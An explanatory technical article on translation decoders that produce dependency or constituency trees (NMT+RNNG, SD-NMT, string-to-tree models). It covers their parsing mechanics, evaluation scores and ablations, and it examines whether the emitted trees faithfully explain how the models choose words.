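# Dependency trees produced by translation decoders as explanations of what the model learned

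## Dependency trees, incremental parsing and translation decoders

A neural machine translation model learns to translate from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, without hand-written grammar rules. Around 2017, several research groups built models that produced a dependency tree along with the translation. A dependency tree is a diagram that links each word of a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. The tree looks like an explanation because a reader who sees the subject, verb and object of an English translation correctly marked may well conclude that the model has learned what a subject is and used that knowledge to choose its words.

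For that conclusion to hold, the tree must fit the sentence, so that a linguist would accept it, and it must also describe what the model did to produce the sentence. An explanation that describes the computation behind an output is faithful, and only a test on the model can establish that, since an unfaithful tree may look just as good on the page. (Translators also use "faithful" for a translation that keeps the meaning of the original, which is a different matter.)

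*Learning to Parse and Translate Improves Neural Machine Translation* (Eriguchi, Tsuruoka and Cho, 2017) joins a translation model to a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The paper prints one English translation of a Japanese sentence about transition temperatures, with a tree that the researchers judge mostly correct. The model computes each next English word from the Japanese sentence, the English words so far and its own internal state. Nothing from the parser enters that calculation, so the words come out the same when the researchers discard the parser, as they do when they only want translations. Even a perfect tree would therefore have played no part in writing the sentence. The tree might still carry some information about the model, because the parser takes the model's internal state as input and training on trees altered that state, but most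 readers would infer more than that from the picture.

### Heads, dependents and phrases

Each link in a dependency tree is an arc from a head, the central word of the pair, to a dependent, which modifies or completes it. A label on the arc names the relation. In *Dependency Parsing*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) analyse the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" as follows.

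| Word | Head | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I | prefer | nsubj (subject) |
| prefer | ROOT | root |
| the | flight | det (determiner) |
| morning | flight | compound |
| flight | prefer | obj (object) |
| through | Denver | case (preposition) |
| Denver | flight | nmod (noun modifier) |

The root of this sentence is "prefer", the one word that depends on no other word. Parsers usually add an artificial node called ROOT and draw an arc from it to the root word, so that every word has exactly one head. Exactly one path then leads from ROOT to each word.

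A constituency tree of the same sentence groups words into phrases instead of linking them in pairs. Written with brackets around the phrases, it is [I [prefer [the [[morning flight] [through Denver]]]]]. "Through Denver" is a prepositional phrase, "the morning flight through Denver" is a noun phrase, and everything from "prefer" onwards is a verb phrase. The dependency tree has no nodes for these phrases, but one can recover some of them by taking a word together with everything below it. For example, "flight" and its descendants form the whole noun phrase. The verb phrase cannot be recovered this way, because "prefer" and its descendants make up the entire sentence, including the subject.

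The labels and some of the heads above follow Universal Dependencies, an open project that has annotated more than 100 languages with a common set of 37 relations. Other schemes attach words differently. *Algorithms for Deterministic Incremental Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, 2008) shows a tree derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences. In its analysis of "effect on financial markets", "effect" is the head of "on", and "on" is the head of "markets". In Universal Dependencies, "effect" would be the head of "markets", and "markets" would be the head of "on". Both words get different heads, though neither analysis misreads the phrase. A tree can therefore be correct only relative to a convention, and a translation model's tree may score lower because it follows a different one.

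### Building a tree from left to right

Translation models write from left to right, so a model that draws a tree as it writes needs a method that works in the same direction. Shift-reduce parsing does. The variant called arc-standard keeps a stack of words that it has not finished with, and has three actions:

- SHIFT puts the next word on top of the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes the top word the head of the word just beneath it, and removes the lower word.
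- RIGHT-ARC makes the lower of the two words the head of the top word, and removes the top word.

Papers on translation often call the two arc actions "reduce". Here is the procedure for "She wrote a letter", with the top of the stack on the right.

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards | New arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | ROOT | |
| 1 | SHIFT | ROOT, She | |
| 2 | SHIFT | ROOT, She, wrote | |
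| 3 | LEFT-ARC (nsubj) | ROOT, wrote | wrote → She |
| 4 | SHIFT | ROOT, wrote, a | |
| 5 | SHIFT | ROOT, wrote, a, letter | |
| 6 | LEFT-ARC (det) | ROOT, wrote, letter | letter → a |
| 7 | RIGHT-ARC (obj) | ROOT, wrote | wrote → letter |
| 8 | RIGHT-ARC (root) | ROOT | ROOT → wrote |

Every word goes onto the stack once and leaves it once, so a sentence of n words takes 2n actions, or eight in this example. Each arc action includes a label, so the 37 relations of Universal Dependencies give 37 versions of each of the two arc actions. With SHIFT, that makes 75 actions to choose from at each step.

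The list of actions determines the tree. A given sentence always has the same starting state, and each action turns the current stack, waiting words and arcs into exactly one new state. Replaying the eight actions therefore always produces the same four arcs, which together with the words make up the tree. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) rely on this in *Sequence-to-Dependency Neural Machine Translation* when they replace the tree with its action sequence, which a neural network can predict one action at a time, much as it predicts words.

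The reverse does not hold, because different sequences can produce the same tree. One could postpone step 3, shift all four words first, and then apply LEFT-ARC, RIGHT-ARC, LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC to get the same arcs. The order hardly matters for a parser reading a finished sentence, but a translation decoder writes a new word at each SHIFT. With the postponed sequence, it would write the whole sentence before drawing any arcs, so no arc could influence any word. One cannot tell from the finished tree which sequence produced it. In training, a fixed rule usually determines the order. The rule that Jurafsky and Martin give applies LEFT-ARC if the training tree contains the arc, otherwise RIGHT-ARC if the top word already has all its own dependents, and otherwise SHIFT. This rule produces the sequence in the table.

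RIGHT-ARC needs the condition about dependents because a word cannot gain any more of them after it leaves the stack. After step 7, a further phrase such as "about money" could no longer attach to "letter". A parser with access to the full sentence can check whether such a phrase follows, but a decoder has not yet written the next word, so taking step 7 commits it in advance to giving "letter" no more dependents. It also cannot remove the arc later, because arcs are permanent in Nivre's definition of incremental parsing.

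The method also limits which trees the decoder can produce. Nivre proved that arc-standard parsing, in a version that links the top of the stack to the next waiting word, can build every projective structure and no others. A tree is projective if, for every arc, all words between the head and the dependent descend from that head, so one can draw the arcs above the sentence without crossings. In "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", the word "late" belongs to "flight", but "this morning", which belongs to "canceled", stands between them. A decoder with arc-standard actions will get such a sentence wrong whatever the model has learned about it. Such crossings are rare in English and more common in languages with freer word order.

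### How a translation model chooses words

The models have two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A decoder then generates the translation one word at a time, tracking its progress in another vector called the hidden state. Before generating each word, the decoder uses a mechanism called attention to compare its hidden state with every encoder vector and convert the results into weights that add up to 1. The source words most relevant at that moment get the heaviest weights, and the decoder uses the weighted sum of the encoder vectors in its prediction. The decoders of 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, which compute each hidden state from the one before. *Machine Translation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), another chapter of the same textbook, describes the transformer as the standard architecture now. The transformer's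 decoder also applies attention to the words already written.

If x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ are the words of the translation, the model's probability for the whole translation is the product of its next-word probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, using log p(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x). The choice of each word yⱼ can depend only on the earlier words y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁ and the input x, and the formula contains no tree.

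Picking the most likely word at each step may miss the most likely sentence. In a made-up example from Jurafsky and Martin, "yes" is the most likely first word, with probability 0.5 against 0.4 for "ok". But the best continuation of "yes" has probability 0.4 and the best continuation of "ok" has 0.7, so the sequence starting with "ok" is more likely overall, at 0.28 against 0.20. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations, typically five to ten, and at each step extending them all and dropping the weakest. A decoder that produces a tree can run the same search over parsing actions.

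A tree can thus affect a translation in two ways while the model is writing it. The next-word probabilities can be conditioned on something computed from the partial tree. Or the search can rank candidates by a score that includes the probability of their parsing actions, so that a fluent candidate with an unlikely tree drops out. If neither happens, trees can have affected the translation only through training.

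### Scores for trees and for translations

The usual scores for a dependency tree count words. The unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, is the share of words with the right head. The labelled attachment score, or LAS, is the share with both the right head and the right label. Suppose a parser returns this for "She wrote a letter":

| Word | Correct head and label | Parser's head and label | Counts for |
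|---|---|---|---|
| She | wrote, nsubj | wrote, nsubj | UAS and LAS |
| wrote | ROOT, root | ROOT, root | UAS and LAS |
| a | letter, det | wrote, det | neither |
| letter | wrote, obj | wrote, iobj | UAS only |

Three of four heads are right, so UAS is 75%. Only two words have both the right head and the right label, so LAS is 50%. The correct label on "a" doesn't count toward LAS because its arc starts from the wrong word. Both scores weight all words equally, so misplacing an article lowers them as much as misplacing the subject, although the subject's arc is much better evidence of whether a model has learned who did what. The "correct" column should come from a gold tree, one that trained people have made or checked. A sentence that a model has just generated has no gold tree, so papers on these decoders tend to report agreement with another parser instead.

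Constituency trees need a different measure, since two analyses of one sentence may contain different numbers of phrases. Precision P is the share of the proposed phrases that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct phrases that the parser found. F1 combines them with equal weight: F1 = 2PR / (P + R) (Singh, 2024, *Natural Language Processing*). Not counting single words, "She wrote a letter" contains three phrases: the sentence itself, "wrote a letter" and "a letter". A parser that finds only the first and last has P = 1 and R = 2/3, so F1 = 0.8. Every analysis contains the whole sentence as a phrase, so the parser always gets that one right. Without it, recall falls to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67, so F1 figures are comparable only between evaluations that all count the whole sentence or all leave it out.

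For the translation itself, most of the experiments on tree-emitting decoders report BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced. It measures how many of the output's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a human translation. If p₁ to p₄ are these four shares, then

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty below 1 for output that is too short. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the human translation contains it. Against the human version "She wrote a letter", the output "She wrote the letter" has p₁ = 3/4 and p₂ = 1/3, but shares no sequence of three words, so its score is zero. For that reason researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the shares. They normally multiply the result by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

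BLEU gives good paraphrases low scores and depends on how a program splits text into words. Jurafsky and Martin now treat it as an older alternative to chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and to measures such as COMET, which are trained to predict human ratings. None of these scores depends on the emitted tree. If BLEU rises after researchers add trees to the training data, the training helped, but the rise alone doesn't show whether the model used any tree while translating.

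### Two meanings of "induced"

Researchers say that a model has "induced" grammatical structure in two different situations. In one, the model learned from examples of trees. Nivre uses the word this way in "treebank-induced classifiers", the components that pick a parser's next action after training on annotated sentences. The decoders of 2017 also learned from trees, but those trees came from a parser. No large collection of translated sentences came with gold trees, and making them by hand would have been too expensive, so the researchers ran an existing parser over the English side of their training data and trained the model to reproduce its output. Eriguchi and colleagues used SyntaxNet, a parser released in 2016, and Wu and colleagues used their own. The model therefore learns the parser's labels, its conventions about prepositions and some of its mistakes. A good tree from such a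 model shows that it can imitate the parser, but not that learning to translate requires grammar or even encourages it.

In the other situation, researchers train the model on sentence pairs alone, without showing it any trees. They either extract a latent tree from its internal workings afterwards or design the model so that it must choose a tree in order to translate. If that tree resembled a linguist's, the resemblance could not come from copying a parser, so it would be much better evidence about what a model learns from translation alone. The tree would also be harder to score, because training gives the model neither a convention for which word is the head nor the dependency labels needed to compute LAS. Eriguchi and colleagues noted that the parsing half of their own model could in principle learn without correct trees, which would remove the need for an external parser, but they left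 this to future research.

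## NMT+RNNG, a decoder that parses its own translation

Eriguchi and colleagues named their model NMT+RNNG because it combines a neural machine translation decoder with a recurrent neural network grammar. The grammar is an older model that generates a sentence and its tree together, using the tree to help choose the words. The tree no longer helps choose the words in NMT+RNNG, and the equations of the two models show why.

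### Recurrent neural network grammars

*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) presented a language model, RNNG, that generates constituency trees. It has three actions. NT(X) opens a phrase of type X, such as a noun phrase (NP) or verb phrase (VP). GEN(x) writes the word x. REDUCE closes the most recent open phrase. The paper's example, "The hungry cat meows", begins as follows, with the top of the stack on the right.

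| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NT(S) | (S |
| 2 | NT(NP) | (S (NP |
| 3 | GEN(The) | (S (NP The |
| 4 | GEN(hungry) | (S (NP The hungry |
| 5 | GEN(cat) | (S (NP The hungry cat |
| 6 | REDUCE | (S (NP The hungry cat) |
| 7 | NT(VP) | (S (NP The hungry cat) (VP |
| 8 | GEN(meows) | (S (NP The hungry cat) (VP meows |

The model keeps three records as it works. The buffer lists the words so far, the stack holds the unfinished tree, and the action history lists all past actions. A type of recurrent network called an LSTM condenses each record into a vector. With o for the buffer, s for the stack and h for the history, the model computes

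u = tanh(W[o; s; h] + c)

where [o; s; h] is the three vectors laid end to end, W and c are learned numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The model scores every permitted action against u and turns the scores into probabilities. If the action is GEN, it picks the word from u as well. At step 8, therefore, the vector that produces "meows" contains information about a finished noun phrase and an open verb phrase.

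REDUCE also replaces the separate vectors for "The", "hungry" and "cat" with a single vector for the whole phrase, an operation called composition. Dyer and colleagues later discovered that their program had left out the last item of every phrase, so the vector for "The hungry cat" did not include "cat". Fixing the mistake raised parsing F1 from 92.4 to 93.3 in English and from 82.7 to 86.9 in Chinese.

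In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) trained versions of the model that each lacked one of the records. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The full RNNG scored 105.2 on English newspaper text. Without the stack it scored 113.1, hardly better than the 113.4 of an ordinary LSTM without trees. Removing the stack took away the composed phrase vectors but no information about the tree, because the buffer and the action history together still determine the whole tree. In an RNNG, composing phrases along the tree therefore makes the next word easier to predict.

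### The translation decoder in place of the buffer

Eriguchi and colleagues changed the grammar in two respects. They used dependency trees, and with them the SHIFT, LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC actions of ordinary shift-reduce parsing. When an arc action joins two items on the stack, a small network composes a vector for the pair:

r = tanh(Wᵣ[r_dependent; r_head; v_action])

They also removed the buffer and put the translation decoder in its place. The two fit the same slot because both are recurrent networks that take in the latest word and update a summary of the words so far. The decoder then produces word j as follows:

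sⱼ = f(sⱼ₋₁, [v(yⱼ₋₁); s̃ⱼ₋₁])

s̃ⱼ = tanh(W_c[sⱼ; cⱼ])

p(yⱼ = y | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x) = softmax(w_y · s̃ⱼ)

Here f is an LSTM, v(yⱼ₋₁) is the vector of the previous word, and cⱼ is the sum of encoder vectors weighted by attention. Each word y in the vocabulary has an output vector w_y, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For the next parsing action the model computes

p(aₜ = a | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ∝ exp(w_a · g(sⱼ, kₜ, hₜ))

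where kₜ is the state of the stack, hₜ is the state of the action history, and g merges them with the decoder state sⱼ. Comparing the inputs of the two models shows what has changed.

| Prediction | Buffer or decoder state | Attention to the source | Stack | Action history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNG, next action | yes | (no source) | yes | yes |
| RNNG, next word | yes | (no source) | yes | yes |
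| NMT+RNNG, next action | yes | through the decoder state | yes | yes |
| NMT+RNNG, next word | yes | yes | no | no |

*Incorporating Syntactic Structure into Neural Machine Translation* (Eriguchi, 2017), a doctoral thesis with a longer account of the model, illustrates it with the sentence "The white dog is sleeping on the sofa". Suppose the model has written "The white dog". Two LEFT-ARC actions attach "white" and then "The" to "dog", and the stack now holds one vector for the phrase. SHIFT then calls for a new word. In an RNNG, the phrase vector would be part of u and help to select "is". In NMT+RNNG, the decoder computes its next state from its own previous results and the word "dog", without using the phrase vector. If the parser had wrongly attached "The" to "white", the probability of each candidate for the next word would have been unchanged.

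The paper describes the decoder as "under control of the actions", which is true only of its timing. The decoder computes a new state only when the parser selects SHIFT, so the parser determines when the next word is produced but not which word it is.

The joint probability of a translation y and an action sequence a makes the same point:

p(y, a | x) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, words so far, x)

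The first product contains no actions, so swapping one tree for another changes only the second. A search that ranked candidates by the joint probability could still have given the tree some influence, but the researchers did not use one. In *目的言語における係り受け構造を考慮したニューラル機械翻訳*, an earlier conference paper in Japanese on the same model, Eriguchi, Cho and Tsuruoka (2017) report that they applied beam search to the decoder alone, with 20 candidates, and predicted no actions while translating. Because they discard the stack and the action history after training, translating takes no more computation than with an ordinary model.

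Trees can therefore affect the words only through training. Kondo, Sudoh and Matsumoto (2026), in *Top-down string-to-dependency Neural Machine Translation*, accordingly classify NMT+RNNG as multi-task learning, in which one network trains on two tasks at once. They put decoders whose words depend on the tree, such as Wu and colleagues' decoder, in a separate class.

### Training on SyntaxNet's trees

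The model trains on both tasks together. For each sentence pair, the objective in the Japanese paper is

log p(y | x) + log p(a | x)

averaged over the training data, with equal weight on the two terms. (The words y also belong behind the bar in the second term, because the parser takes them as input.) Training raises this sum by adjusting every number that contributed to a prediction. The decoder state contributes to the choice of action, so a wrong action leads to changes in the decoder and, through it, in the encoder. Eriguchi and colleagues expect this to make the whole model "aware of the syntactic structure of the target language".

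Parsing also affects translation through the English word vectors, which the stack and the decoder share. Training the parser to build better phrases changes the vectors the decoder uses. In preliminary experiments for the Japanese paper, this sharing improved the translations. In that version, the stack and the action history also started from the encoder's final states, which connected the parsing task directly to the encoder.

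The correct actions came from SyntaxNet, a parser that Andor, Alberti and colleagues released with *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016). It found the right head for 94.61% of words in Wall Street Journal text, which they called the best published result at the time. Eriguchi and colleagues used SyntaxNet without further training and converted its trees into sequences of actions, drawn from a set of 80 to 82 depending on the language pair. The end-of-sentence marker served as ROOT.

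SyntaxNet parsed the English without the source sentence, which limits what the translation model can learn from its parses. The thesis illustrates the conversion with "I see a girl with a telescope", where the action sequence attaches "with" to "girl". A Japanese version could make it clear that the viewer has the telescope, but SyntaxNet could not use that information. The translation model would then learn to produce the wrong tree, even though it has the source. The translation model also has a smaller vocabulary than SyntaxNet, which parsed the original text before the researchers replaced rare words with a single placeholder.

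Unlike SyntaxNet, the parser in NMT+RNNG must also choose each action before the following English words exist. Andor and colleagues found that a parser can lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy if it has no access to upcoming words and converts its scores into probabilities separately at each step, as NMT+RNNG does. When the beginning of a sentence fits two analyses, such a parser has to divide its probability between them immediately, and later words cannot restore the probability it gave to the wrong one. SyntaxNet avoids most of this loss by scoring whole sequences of actions against each other. The decoder state in NMT+RNNG partly compensates because it carries information about the source sentence, and so about what is still to come. Nobody has measured how much this makes up for the missing words.

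The model needs SyntaxNet only to prepare its training data, and Eriguchi's public code for the model, *NMT+RNNG*, lists the parser as optional. Dyer and colleagues had noted that an RNNG could in principle learn without trees in its training data, and *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) applied the idea to language modelling, with a simplified RNNG that builds unlabelled binary trees. All the published results for NMT+RNNG, however, come from training on SyntaxNet's trees.

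### Translation scores

Eriguchi and colleagues tested the model on translation into English from German, Russian, Czech and Japanese. The Japanese sentences came from scientific papers and the others from news commentary. All the training sets were small and contained no sentence longer than 50 words. The baseline was the same translation model without the grammar. Besides BLEU, they reported RIBES, which measures how closely a translation's word order matches that of a human translation.

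| Source language | Training pairs | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, NMT+RNNG | RIBES, baseline | RIBES, NMT+RNNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 166,313 | 16.61 | 16.41 | 73.75 | 75.03 |
| Russian | 131,492 | 12.03 | 12.46 | 69.56 | 71.04 |
| Czech | 134,453 | 11.22 | 12.06 | 69.59 | 70.39 |
| Japanese | 100,000 | 17.88 | 18.84 | 71.27 | 72.25 |

BLEU rose by 0.43 to 0.96 points for three of the four languages and fell by 0.20 for German. RIBES rose for all four, by 0.80 to 1.48 points. Every gain was statistically significant at p < 0.005. The significance test resamples sentences from the test set, so it shows that the gains do not depend on a few favorable sentences, but it does not measure how much the scores would vary across training runs with different random initializations.

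The consistent rise in RIBES, including for German, fits the idea that training on trees improves word order. It is less clear that the improvement comes from knowledge of grammar. The Japanese paper compares two translations of a sentence whose human version is "The comparative research was carried out using various tunneling spectroscopy technologies". The baseline wrote "The comparison was compared using the various tunneling spectroscopy", and NMT+RNNG wrote "The comparative study was carried out using various tunneling spectroscopy". The second is clearly better, but because of its word choice, since the baseline already had a subject, a matching verb and a "using" phrase in the right places.

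The researchers suggest that, with so little training data, the baseline had not learned well enough which words are similar in meaning, and that the parsing task helped because it trained the same word vectors. They expected more data to solve part of the problem without any trees, but left larger experiments for later. Adding the grammar raised the score on the Japanese development set (sentences set aside for tuning) by 0.88 points, from 17.69 to 18.57. Adding dropout, a common precaution against overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised it by another 0.60, to 19.17. The paper gives no score for a baseline with dropout, so part of the grammar's benefit may also have come from reducing overfitting.

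### Training without one of the components

The researchers trained versions that each lacked one part of the grammar to find out which parts mattered. They could not remove the decoder, so in the version "without buffer" they only stopped the parser from using the decoder state. Both papers report BLEU for these versions on the Japanese development set.

| Version | Japanese paper | English paper |
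|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no grammar | 17.69 | 17.75 |
| Full NMT+RNNG | 18.57 | 18.60 |
| Parser without decoder state | 17.71 | 18.02 |
| Parser without action history | 17.83 | 17.94 |
| Parser without stack | 17.64 | 17.58 |

The two sets of results differ by up to 0.3 points for the same version, which is about as large as some of the gaps within each column. In both sets, the full model scores best and removing the stack lowers the score most, but the sets differ on whether the decoder state or the action history matters more.

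Eriguchi and colleagues point out that Kuncoro and colleagues also found the stack to be the most important component for parsing. The two results are only loosely similar, because an RNNG uses its stack each time it chooses a word, so removing the stack deprives word prediction of an input. NMT+RNNG translates without a stack, and every model in the table translated without a grammar. The scores therefore compare ways of training the decoder, and a drop in BLEU does not show that the translations depended on a tree.

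The table gives weak evidence about how training on trees helps. In the version without a stack, the parser still used the decoder state, so parsing errors still altered the decoder. If that were enough to improve the decoder's syntax and therefore its translations, BLEU should have risen above the baseline, but it was slightly below in both papers. In the version without the decoder state, parsing errors could no longer reach the decoder through that state, but the shared word vectors still connected the two tasks. That version beat the baseline by 0.27 points in the English paper and by almost nothing in the Japanese one. The Japanese paper suggests that the stack matters because it composes phrases directly from word vectors, so the vectors come to encode information about which words depend on which. The results are consistent with this explanation, though the full model did better than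 any version with only one of the two connections, and the differences are too small to be conclusive.

If the explanation is right, much of what the model gained from the trees is in its vectors for individual words. Syntax would still affect the translations, but the effect would be diffuse, and a reader could not find it in the arcs drawn over a particular sentence.

### The published trees

There is little evidence on the quality of the trees. The English paper shows only one, for the translation "The transition temperature has not been realized over 120 K". The researchers found the words by beam search and the actions by greedy search, which takes the most likely action at each step and never goes back. They judge the parsing "mostly correct" with "a few errors", such as a wrong label between "The" and "transition". Neither this paper nor the Japanese one reports UAS, LAS or any other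 score for the trees.

The chapter on the model in Eriguchi's thesis repeats the same translation scores and verdict, without a fuller evaluation. It adds two more example trees and prints the complete action sequences for the transition-temperature sentence and one other. Readers can replay these sequences and count the correct heads, provided they judge correctness by the convention in the thesis's sample tree, where a preposition is the head of the noun after it.

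By that count, the transition-temperature tree has the right head for five of its eleven words and punctuation marks. It correctly makes "realized" the root, but most of the other content words have the wrong head. The tree for the additional sentence, "And, the critical current was estimated from the magnetization measurement", has four of twelve heads right and makes "magnetization" the root instead of "estimated". Two sentences are too few to estimate the model's average accuracy, and the thesis does not explain how Eriguchi selected them. But most of the heads in both trees are wrong, so "mostly correct" is a poor guide to what the model produces.

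The thesis suggests two uses for the trees: choosing the more grammatical of several translations, and analysing the sentences that the model generates. The first would require ranking translations by the probability of their parsing actions, which the experiments did not do. For analysis, a correct arc is hard to interpret because the parser uses both the decoder state and the stack, which contains the English words. A correct arc that came from the decoder state would be evidence that the decoder represents the grammatical relation, but a parser can also find subjects and objects from the words alone, as SyntaxNet does. The version of the model whose parser had no access to the decoder state could have helped to separate the two sources. If its trees had been just as accurate, the decoder state would have added nothing to them, but the researchers reported only its BLEU score.

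## Decoders that use the tree to choose the next word

Wu and colleagues built SD-NMT (sequence-to-dependency neural machine translation) in the same year as NMT+RNNG. Its decoder uses the unfinished tree to choose each word, so unlike NMT+RNNG, it cannot translate with its parser switched off.

A mistake by an ordinary translation model illustrates why a decoder might use the tree. Given a Chinese sentence, the model wrote "foreigners to Venezuela who attack the Venezuelan government is facing serious consequences". The verb "is" agrees with "government", the word just before it, but its subject is "foreigners", eight words back. Once the relative clause is attached below "foreigners" in a dependency tree, that one word represents the whole phrase, so a decoder that uses the tree has a plural noun next to the position of the verb.

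### SD-NMT's two networks

The decoder consists of two recurrent networks, one for parsing actions and one for words. At each step, the action network first predicts an action. If the action is SHIFT, the word network computes a new state and outputs a word. If it is LEFT-ARC or RIGHT-ARC, the word network copies its previous state and outputs nothing.

Up to this point the parser controls only the timing, as in NMT+RNNG. SD-NMT adds a vector K, the syntactic context, which it computes from the top of the stack:

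K = tanh(W[w₀; w₁] + U[b₀ₗ; b₀ᵣ; b₁ₗ; b₁ᵣ])

Here w₀ and w₁ are the vectors of the top two words on the stack. Each b combines one of those words with its leftmost (l) or rightmost (r) dependent in the partial tree, W and U are learned weights, and zeros replace any missing word. K therefore depends on at most six words. It contains no arc labels, so relabelling a subject as an object would not change it, although Wu and colleagues partly credit its success to the "dependency relationships" of those dependents.

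Both networks use K in their predictions:

p(aⱼ) = g(s′ⱼ, aⱼ₋₁, cⱼ, Kⱼ)

p(yⱼ) = g(sⱼ, yⱼ₋₁, cⱼ, Kⱼ)

Here s′ is the state of the action network, s is the state of the word network, and c is the attention-weighted sum of the encoder vectors. The function g stands for the layers that turn these inputs into probabilities. The tree also affects c, because the attention mechanism compares the source words with the joined states of both networks. Each arc action includes a label, so labels can affect word choice through c.

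The paper's own example is the translation "who are you". It leaves out the labels and the end of the sentence.

| Step | Action | Word written | Stack afterwards | New arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT | who | who | |
| 2 | SHIFT | are | who, are | |
| 3 | LEFT-ARC | | are | are → who |
| 4 | SHIFT | you | are, you | |
| 5 | RIGHT-ARC | | are | are → you |

When the model chooses "you" at step 4, K contains "are" as the top word and "who" as its leftmost dependent. If the model had shifted without first adding the arc, K would have contained the same two words as separate stack items, and the probabilities for the third word would have been different. The tree that the model outputs with its translation is therefore part of the computation that chooses the next word.

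In such a short sentence, K brings back only words that the word network has just processed, so its benefit should appear in longer ones. In an example from Wu and colleagues, their model's translation begins "only when the safety of the workers is guaranteed", while the baseline wrote "the safety of construction workers have been guaranteed". They say the model had already merged "of the workers" into "safety", so K supplied a singular noun. This explanation fits the architecture, but they did not test it by giving the model a different tree at that point.

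The training trees came from the researchers' in-house parser. An external parser used this way is called a teacher parser. During training, K is always computed from the teacher parser's tree, so the model is never trained on its own parsing errors. During translation, K is computed from the model's own actions, and a parsing error can lead to a poor choice of words.

### The search score

SD-NMT also ranks candidate translations partly by their trees. For a candidate with n words and l actions, the score is

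score = (1/l) Σ log p(aⱼ) + (1/n) Σ log p(yⱼ)

where the second sum covers only the steps that write a word. Dividing by l and n gives the average action and the average word equal weight. In a made-up case, one candidate averages −0.9 per word and −0.5 per action, and another averages −1.0 and −0.2. The second wins by −1.2 to −1.4, although its words are less likely. The tree therefore affects both the next-word probabilities and the ranking of candidates.

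### SD-NMT's translation results

For Chinese to English, Wu and colleagues trained on about two million sentence pairs and tested on four sets from NIST, the US standards agency. They compared SD-NMT with an ordinary recurrent model and with a version of SD-NMT without K.

| Test set | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, SD-NMT without K | BLEU, SD-NMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 38.07 | 38.83 | 39.38 |
| 2006 | 38.95 | 39.23 | 41.81 |
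| 2008 | 31.61 | 31.92 | 33.06 |
| 2012 | 28.95 | 29.72 | 31.43 |
| Average | 34.39 | 34.93 | 36.42 |

The full model gained 2.03 points on average, of which 1.49 depended on K. K's contribution ranged from 0.55 points on the 2005 set to 2.58 on the 2006 set.

This is much better evidence than BLEU gave for NMT+RNNG, because K is an input to word prediction. But how much of the 1.49 points comes from syntax is still unclear. Removing K also deprived the action network of the top of the stack, so that version may have parsed worse. It also still used trees, since attention used the action network's state and the search counted actions. K also connects word prediction directly to a few earlier words, which might help a recurrent network even if a poor tree selected them. Kondo and colleagues mention a tree-based decoder from 2018 that scored best with balanced binary trees unrelated to syntax,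 which makes this plausible.

In Japanese-to-English translation with a million sentence pairs from scientific papers, BLEU rose from 23.50 to 25.93 and RIBES, the word-order score, rose from 74.59 to 75.40. Wu and colleagues did not test a version without K on this task. SD-NMT took about twice as long to run as the baseline.

They also varied the width of the beam for actions while holding the word beam at 12. The averages over their four Chinese-English test sets are:

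| Action beam | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average BLEU | 34.2 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.4 |

With a beam of 2, SD-NMT did slightly worse than the baseline, so relying on the tree can also hurt a model's translations. Wu and colleagues concluded that a wider beam produced better trees, which in turn produced better translations. But they inferred that the trees improved, without measuring them at different beam widths. Their only agreement scores, one UAS and one LAS, come from a selected set of translations and are not broken down by beam width. A wider beam also lets the search consider more combinations of words and actions, so it may find a better translation even if the trees are no better.

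### Trees written out as text

A decoder can also condition its words on a tree without any special network, if it writes the tree as part of the output. Aharoni and Goldberg (2017), in *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation*, trained an ordinary recurrent translation model on English sentences with the brackets of their constituency trees. For the German "Jane hatte eine Katze.", the model's output is

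(ROOT (S (NP Jane )NP (VP had (NP a cat )NP )VP . )S )ROOT

Each bracket with its label is a single token, which the model predicts in the same way as a word. Researchers call the resulting sequence of brackets and words a linearised tree. Every prediction depends on all the tokens so far, so when the model predicts "had", its history contains a finished noun phrase and an open verb phrase. An RNNG has the same information at that point, but it also composes the noun phrase into one vector. This model's recurrent network has to learn what the brackets mean. It is not constrained to use them or to close them properly, yet it produced valid trees for 5,970 of 6,003 development sentences. A program then deletes the brackets to leave the translation.

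The teacher parser was BLLIP, a constituency parser. With 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs, BLEU was almost unchanged on the 2015 test set (27.33 for the baseline and 27.36 with trees) and rose from 31.19 to 32.13 on the 2016 set. On the small German, Russian and Czech news collections that Eriguchi and colleagues had also used, the gains ranged from 0.34 to 1.97 points. When Aharoni and Goldberg asked people to compare 500 pairs of translations, they preferred the tree model's version in 186 cases and the baseline's in 154.

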